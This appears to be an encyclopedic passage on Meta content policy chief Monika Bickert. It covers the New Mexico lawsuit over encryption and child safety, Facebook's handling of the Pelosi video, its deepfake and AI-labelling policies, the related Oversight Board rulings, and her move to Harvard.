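Bickert's messages became public because New Mexico sued Meta. Raúl Torrez, the state's attorney general, filed the complaint in December 2023, according to IAPP, an association of privacy professionals. He alleged that Meta let predators reach underage users. To get around Section 230, the state targeted how Meta designed and ran its products rather than what users posted, according to a briefing by the New Mexico Department of Justice. Meta had to hand over internal documents during the case, and a filing that quoted Bickert became public in February 2026.

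The jury trial ran from 2 February to 24 March 2026, according to the New Mexico Courts' *Findings of Fact, Conclusions of Law, and Judgment, Order, and Decree* (2026). According to KANW's *New Mexico judge orders Meta to pay $567M* (2026), jurors found that Meta had misled the public about the risks its sites posed to young users' mental health and about the danger of sexual exploitation. They counted 75,000 violations of the state's Unfair Practices Act, and the penalty of $5,000 for each came to $375 million. The state had asked for more than five times as much, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026).

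In August, after a second phase, held without a jury, Judge Bryan Biedscheid ordered Meta to pay another $567 million. He also ordered safeguards for users in New Mexico, including a limit of 90 hours a month for those under 18 (Huamani and Schuettler, 2026, *A New Mexico judge ordered new child safeguards for Meta*). Meta said it would appeal both decisions.

The state's use of encryption as evidence alarmed some security experts. Schneier, in *New Mexico's Meta Ruling and Encryption*, endorsed an argument by the technology writer Mike Masnick, who wrote that encryption protects billions of people from data breaches, hostile governments, stalkers and abusive partners. Masnick argued that if a court can treat encryption as negligence because a few criminals benefit, the same reasoning would apply to the post and the telephone. He also feared that companies would stop writing down their doubts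 once lawyers could show those records to a jury.

Bickert's messages are a good example of what Masnick wants companies to protect, because a senior employee warned of a risk and, by Meta's account, the product improved as a result. But Masnick's comparison with the telephone leaves out Davis's point that Facebook also introduced strangers to children. The state also argued that Meta misrepresented how safe its plan was, and Bickert's remark about "gross misstatements" is relevant to that charge. A defence of encryption does not answer it, because a company can be right to encrypt messages and still mislead people about the risks.

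### The reply to Frances Haugen

In autumn 2021 Frances Haugen, a former Facebook product manager, revealed that she was the source of tens of thousands of leaked internal documents. She told a Senate subcommittee that Facebook's leaders knew how to make Facebook and Instagram safer but had put profits before people. She said that ranking posts by engagement (how much people react to them) was fanning ethnic violence in countries such as Ethiopia.

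Bickert again defended the company. She agreed that Facebook was a business and made a profit, but wrote that the idea that it did so at the expense of safety "misunderstands where our own commercial interests lie", as Horwitz quotes her. She had made a similar argument to Congress in 2018, saying that a safe service was in Facebook's business interest. The argument gives the company a long-term reason to care about safety, but it doesn't show that managers chose safety when a particular change threatened growth, which was what Haugen disputed.

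The 2019 messages don't establish that Bickert disbelieved what she wrote in this reply. She sent them more than two years earlier, about a different decision. In the published excerpts she complains that Facebook was giving up safety for encryption and overstating what it could still do, and she doesn't mention profit. The messages do show that by 2021 she had seen the company go ahead with a plan she considered unsafe, so she knew that its commercial interests did not always lead it to choose safety.

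## Deepfakes, AI-generated content and the move to Harvard, 2019 to 2026

In May 2019, two months after she privately objected to the encryption plan, Bickert went on CNN to defend Facebook's decision to leave up a doctored video of Nancy Pelosi, then Speaker of the House. She later announced two changes to Facebook's rules on such videos. In January 2020 the company began removing some deepfakes, meaning video, audio or images made with AI that show people saying or doing things they never said or did. In 2024 it stopped removing them just for being fake and began labeling them instead.

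### The slowed-down Pelosi video

A group called Politics WatchDog posted the video on 22 May 2019. It showed Pelosi at a think-tank event, slowed down so that she seemed to slur her words. Facebook took about 32 hours to limit its spread, according to CNN (2019), because the company was waiting for an outside fact-checker to rate it. The fact-checkers first had to find audio and forensics experts who could confirm the manipulation. After LeadStories, one of the fact-checkers, published its findings, Facebook showed the video to fewer people and told those who saw or shared it that it was false, whereas YouTube removed it.

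Anderson Cooper asked Bickert on 24 May why the video was still up. She replied that Facebook had acted, that independent fact-checkers should judge what was true, and that users should make "their own informed choice about what to believe". She made an exception for falsehoods linked to violence, terrorism or public safety, according to Axios' *Doctored Pelosi video shows Facebook's challenge ahead of 2020* (2019).

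Cooper asked why Facebook could remove 3.39 billion fake accounts in six months but not one clearly fake video. According to Mediaite's *Anderson Cooper Grills Facebook Exec Over Pelosi Video*, Bickert answered that the Community Standards covered fake accounts. This was accurate, since Facebook had no rule that posts must be true, but it doesn't justify treating fake accounts and fake videos differently. Her own team wrote the standards and could have proposed such a rule for doctored videos. When Cooper said that a company in the news business had to do it right, she said Facebook was in the social media business.

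Jason Kint, who ran an association of digital publishers, told CNN that responding so late, and only after hearing from third parties, hardly counted as taking action. Pelosi said on 29 May that she no longer believed Facebook was spreading false information "unwittingly", according to KSL TV's *Pelosi Slams Facebook For Not Removing Altered Video* (2019).

Bickert's argument supports what Facebook did after the fact-check better than what it did before. People can make an informed choice only if they have the information, and Facebook gave viewers no warning for the first 32 hours.

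### Two tests for removal

On 6 January 2020 Bickert published a new policy in a post called "Enforcing Against Manipulated Media". Facebook would remove a video only if it met both of these tests, which Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *Facebook announces ban on manipulated media* (2020) reproduces:

1. Someone has edited or synthesised the video, beyond adjustments for clarity or quality, in ways that an average person would not notice, and it would probably mislead viewers into thinking that a person in it said words they did not say.
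2. The video is the product of AI or machine learning that merges, replaces or superimposes content so that the result looks authentic.

The policy exempted parody and satire. It also exempted videos edited only to omit words or change their order, according to Meta's text of the rule.

The Pelosi video failed both tests. Slowing down a recording takes ordinary editing software, not AI, and Pelosi had said the words, only faster. Because she had said them, the video would have stayed up even if someone had used AI to slow it down. A deepfake of a politician silently taking a bribe would have passed the AI test but failed the one about spoken words.

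Videos that the policy didn't cover could still break another rule, such as the ban on nudity, or be sent to fact-checkers. In a post quoted in Hyperallergic's *Critics Say Facebook's Measures to Limit Manipulated Videos Are Insufficient* (2020), Bickert said Facebook labelled false videos rather than removing them all because people would still find them elsewhere online, and a label at least gave viewers some context. But the same reasoning applies to the deepfakes that Facebook had just decided to remove. In her written testimony to Congress that week, Bickert said the policy was aimed at "the most sophisticated attempts to mislead people". That explains why Facebook singled out deepfakes, but crude edits can also mislead people.

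Bickert gave that testimony to a House Energy and Commerce subcommittee on 8 January. Its chair, Jan Schakowsky, called the policy "wholly inadequate" in her opening statement, according to the committee's transcript, *Americans at Risk* (2021). Schakowsky asked whether Facebook would have taken down the Pelosi video under the new policy. "It would not fall under that policy," Bickert said, adding that Facebook's other misinformation rules would still apply. She also confirmed that the policy did not cover videos in which only the image was altered.

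Members found other weaknesses in the policy. Larry Bucshon, an Indiana Republican, asked who the "average person" was. Bickert said Facebook had been discussing such questions with more than 50 experts, but she did not offer a definition. Frank Pallone, the full committee's chairman, summarised the policy as covering AI videos "intended to mislead", and Bickert agreed. But the written test depends on a video's likely effect on viewers and does not mention its creator's intent.

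Joan Donovan, who studied online manipulation at Harvard, said she understood why the policy was narrow but was concerned about enforcement. Platforms applied their rules unevenly to "cheapfakes", which people make with simple editing tools, and nobody yet had a consistent way to detect deepfakes, she said. To help with detection, Facebook had joined Microsoft, the BBC and several universities in the Deepfake Detection Challenge. It paid for prizes and for a new set of videos, made with consenting participants, that researchers could use to train and compare detection tools.

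Bickert wrote in her post that deepfakes were "still rare on the internet" (quoted in Newcomb, 2020, *Facebook Deepfake Video Ban May Set Off ‘Cat and Mouse’ Game*). Facebook had thus banned a kind of fake that few people had encountered, while still sending the more common kind to fact-checkers.

### The looped Biden clip

The policy's limits came up again in a case about President Joe Biden. In October 2022, Biden went to vote with his adult granddaughter, placed an "I Voted" sticker above her chest, where she had told him to put it, and kissed her on the cheek. In May 2023, a Facebook user posted a seven-second video that looped the moment of contact, so that he seemed to be touching her inappropriately. The caption called him a "sick pedophile". A second user reported the post, and Meta left it up.

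The Oversight Board agreed with Meta that the policy did not cover the clip, because it was not made with AI and it misrepresented Biden's actions rather than his words. The Board also thought the loop was too obvious to fool most people. But in *Altered Video of President Biden*, published on 5 February 2024, it called the policy "incoherent".

The Board objected mainly that the policy depended on how a video was made rather than on the harm it might do. Most phones can edit video, and an edit made without AI can be just as misleading. The Board saw no good reason to exclude audio, or to treat invented words differently from invented actions. It also found that Meta had published the policy in two places with different wording.

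Its recommendations would have made the policy both broader and milder. Under them, Meta would cover audio, actions and every method of editing, and say which harms it wanted to prevent, such as interference with voting. If a fake broke no other rule, Meta would label it and leave it up. A label restricts speech much less than removal does, so a company can apply it to far more posts.

### From removal to labels

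Meta accepted the argument. It had started its own review in spring 2023 and consulted more than 120 people and organisations in 34 countries, according to Meta's *Altered Video of President Biden* (2024). It had also surveyed more than 23,000 people in 13 countries, 82% of whom favoured warning labels on AI content that showed people saying things they had not said.

Bickert announced the new approach in April 2024, in a post called "Our Approach to Labeling AI-Generated Content and Manipulated Media". Meta would start putting "Made with AI" labels on video, audio and images in May, and in July it would stop removing videos solely because they broke the 2020 policy. It would still remove any post, AI-made or not, that broke its other rules, such as those on voter interference, bullying or incitement.

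Meta planned to find AI content by asking people to disclose it when they uploaded it and by looking for signals that AI tools leave in the files they produce. The Coalition for Content Provenance and Authenticity (C2PA), for example, has a standard for storing a record of a file's origin inside the file, where a platform's software can read it. This works only if the tool adds the record and nobody removes it before posting.

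The new rules also included a more prominent label for any content digitally created or altered, with or without AI, that posed a "particularly high risk" of deceiving the public on an important matter. Meta could therefore have put its own warning on the Pelosi video under these rules without waiting for a fact-checker.

Meta said it was implementing all three of the Board's recommendations in full. This overstated its response to the first, because the standard label still applied only to AI content. For content edited without AI, Meta said only that it "may" apply a label if it judged the risk to be high.

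In July 2024, about two months after introducing the ordinary label, Meta changed its wording from "Made with AI" to "AI info". Photographers had complained that the original label was appearing on real photographs they had only retouched. The new wording was less likely to be wrong about a particular photograph, but it was also less informative.

### The January 2025 changes

On 7 January 2025 Joel Kaplan, Meta's chief global affairs officer, announced a much wider loosening of the company's speech rules. Meta would end its fact-checking programme in the United States, replace it with notes written by users, and drop some restrictions on subjects such as immigration and gender. According to The Jerusalem Post's *Meta rejects claims 2025 policy changes fueled rise in antisemitic content*, the company also began relying more on users to report hateful content and less on searching for it itself.

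This reversed two things Bickert had defended in public. On CNN she had said independent fact-checkers should decide what was false. At the January 2020 hearing she had told members that, in her seven years in charge, enforcement had gone from "primarily reactive" to "primarily proactive".

She still led content policy when Kaplan made the announcement, so her team presumably worked on the new wording. It is unclear whether she proposed the changes, accepted them or argued against them. Her earlier public statements are a poor guide to what she thought of them, given how far her private view of encryption differed from what she later told MPs.

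The Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group, reported in June 2026 that hateful comments on Facebook had quadrupled since 2025 (Hutchinson, 2026, *Meta’s lax community standards have led to increased harassment*). Meta has denied that its changes caused a rise in antisemitic content. A count of comments alone cannot separate the effect of the new rules from a change in what people were writing.

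### How the labels worked in practice

Meta often failed to apply its labels. In late 2025 the Oversight Board considered a manipulated protest video, seen by about 100,000 people, in support of Rodrigo Duterte, the former Philippine president. Meta's software had flagged the video and queued it for fact-checkers, but they had too many posts to get to it. The Board agreed that the video could stay up but said it should have carried a high-risk label, according to Engadget's *Meta's Oversight Board is fine with leaving manipulated content on Facebook*.

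An AI-generated video about the war between Israel and Iran reached many more people, with more than 700,000 views. A Facebook page presenting itself as a news source posted it on 15 June 2025, and it appeared to show ruined buildings in the Israeli city of Haifa. Six users reported the post, but nobody at Meta reviewed it. When the Board took up the case, Meta said the post needed no label. Meta looked into the accounts behind the page only after the Board asked about them, then disabled three and removed the page.

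In March 2026 the Oversight Board's *Board Calls for New Rules on Deceptive AI During Conflicts* explained why so few videos got a label. A video received even the basic "AI info" label only if the person who posted it disclosed the use of AI, or if someone escalated it to the content policy team, which rarely happened. People who want to deceive viewers have little reason to disclose their use of AI, so labelling their videos depended on Bickert's team, which could look at only a tiny share of posts. The Board was also concerned by reports that Meta labelled only some of the output of its own AI tools. It asked for a separate Community Standard on AI-generated content, better detection tools, and many more high-risk labels.

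A case from Scotland is the best test of Meta's move from removal to labels. In November 2025 a Facebook user posted a realistic video in which a Labour councillor appeared to say that refugees were welcome "even if they rape our women". She had never said it. She and another person reported the video, but no human reviewed it. When the Board raised the case, Meta concluded that the video broke no rule and did not merit an AI label.

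Under the 2020 policy, Meta would probably have had to remove this video, which appears to have used AI to make a real person seem to say something she hadn't said. The only doubt is whether an average person would have noticed the manipulation, since the sound did not quite match her face. Under the 2024 policy, Meta did not even label the video.

The Board ordered Meta to remove the video in September 2026, but as hate speech against refugees. In the Oversight Board's *AI Video Faking UK Politician’s Immigration Views* (2026), a majority held that misinformation alone would have called for a high-risk label rather than removal. This was consistent with the Board's earlier position on labels, but some members disagreed, partly because Meta applied so few of them in practice. Their objection is serious, because the case for labels over removal depends on viewers seeing them.

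On the same day, the Board ordered the removal of a deepfake of a Muslim campaigner and made nine recommendations, according to Constantin (2026), *Oversight Board says Meta's deepfake rules are fundamentally inadequate*. The Board found the rules inadequate (Bell, 2026, *Oversight Board says Meta's rules for AI deepfakes are 'consistently and fundamentally inadequate'*).

Facebook has since stopped recommending realistic AI content that its creators have not labelled, and now restricts the whole profile or Page of repeat offenders, Hutchinson (2026) reported on 2 December in *Facebook expands AI disclosures*. Creators can restore a post's reach by adding the label or asking for a review. The policy gives honest but careless creators a reason to disclose, but it does less about the problem in the Haifa case, because Meta still has to detect the AI content first.

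### Guardrails for generative AI

According to her Harvard Law School biography, Bickert was also responsible at Meta for "setting guardrails for the training of generative AI models and features". Such guardrails usually limit the material developers use to train a model or what they teach it to produce. They apply much earlier than labels, which concern posts that someone has already uploaded.

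The biography does not name any models or rules, or say when she did this work. It places the work within her job as head of content policy, but that is not enough to credit or blame her for any particular rule governing Meta's chatbots or image generators. According to the same biography, by the time she left, her job had grown to include overseeing Meta's policies on cybersecurity, human rights and youth safety, and the team that dealt with government regulation of online content.

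### Leaving for Harvard

Bickert told colleagues in an internal post that she was leaving to teach at Harvard Law School. She wrote that she had long been interested in teaching. Horwitz reported her departure on 27 March 2026, three days after the verdict in the New Mexico trial, but did not connect it to the verdict. Kaplan praised her work in a statement.

She planned to stay until August and work on the handover with Kevin Martin, who oversaw Meta's global policy team. Horwitz describes Martin as her partner in the handover, not her successor.

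The second of her two Harvard titles for 2026–2027 is Steven and Maureen Klinsky Visiting Professor of Practice for Leadership and Progress. Universities generally use "professor of practice" for people they appoint for their professional experience rather than their academic research.
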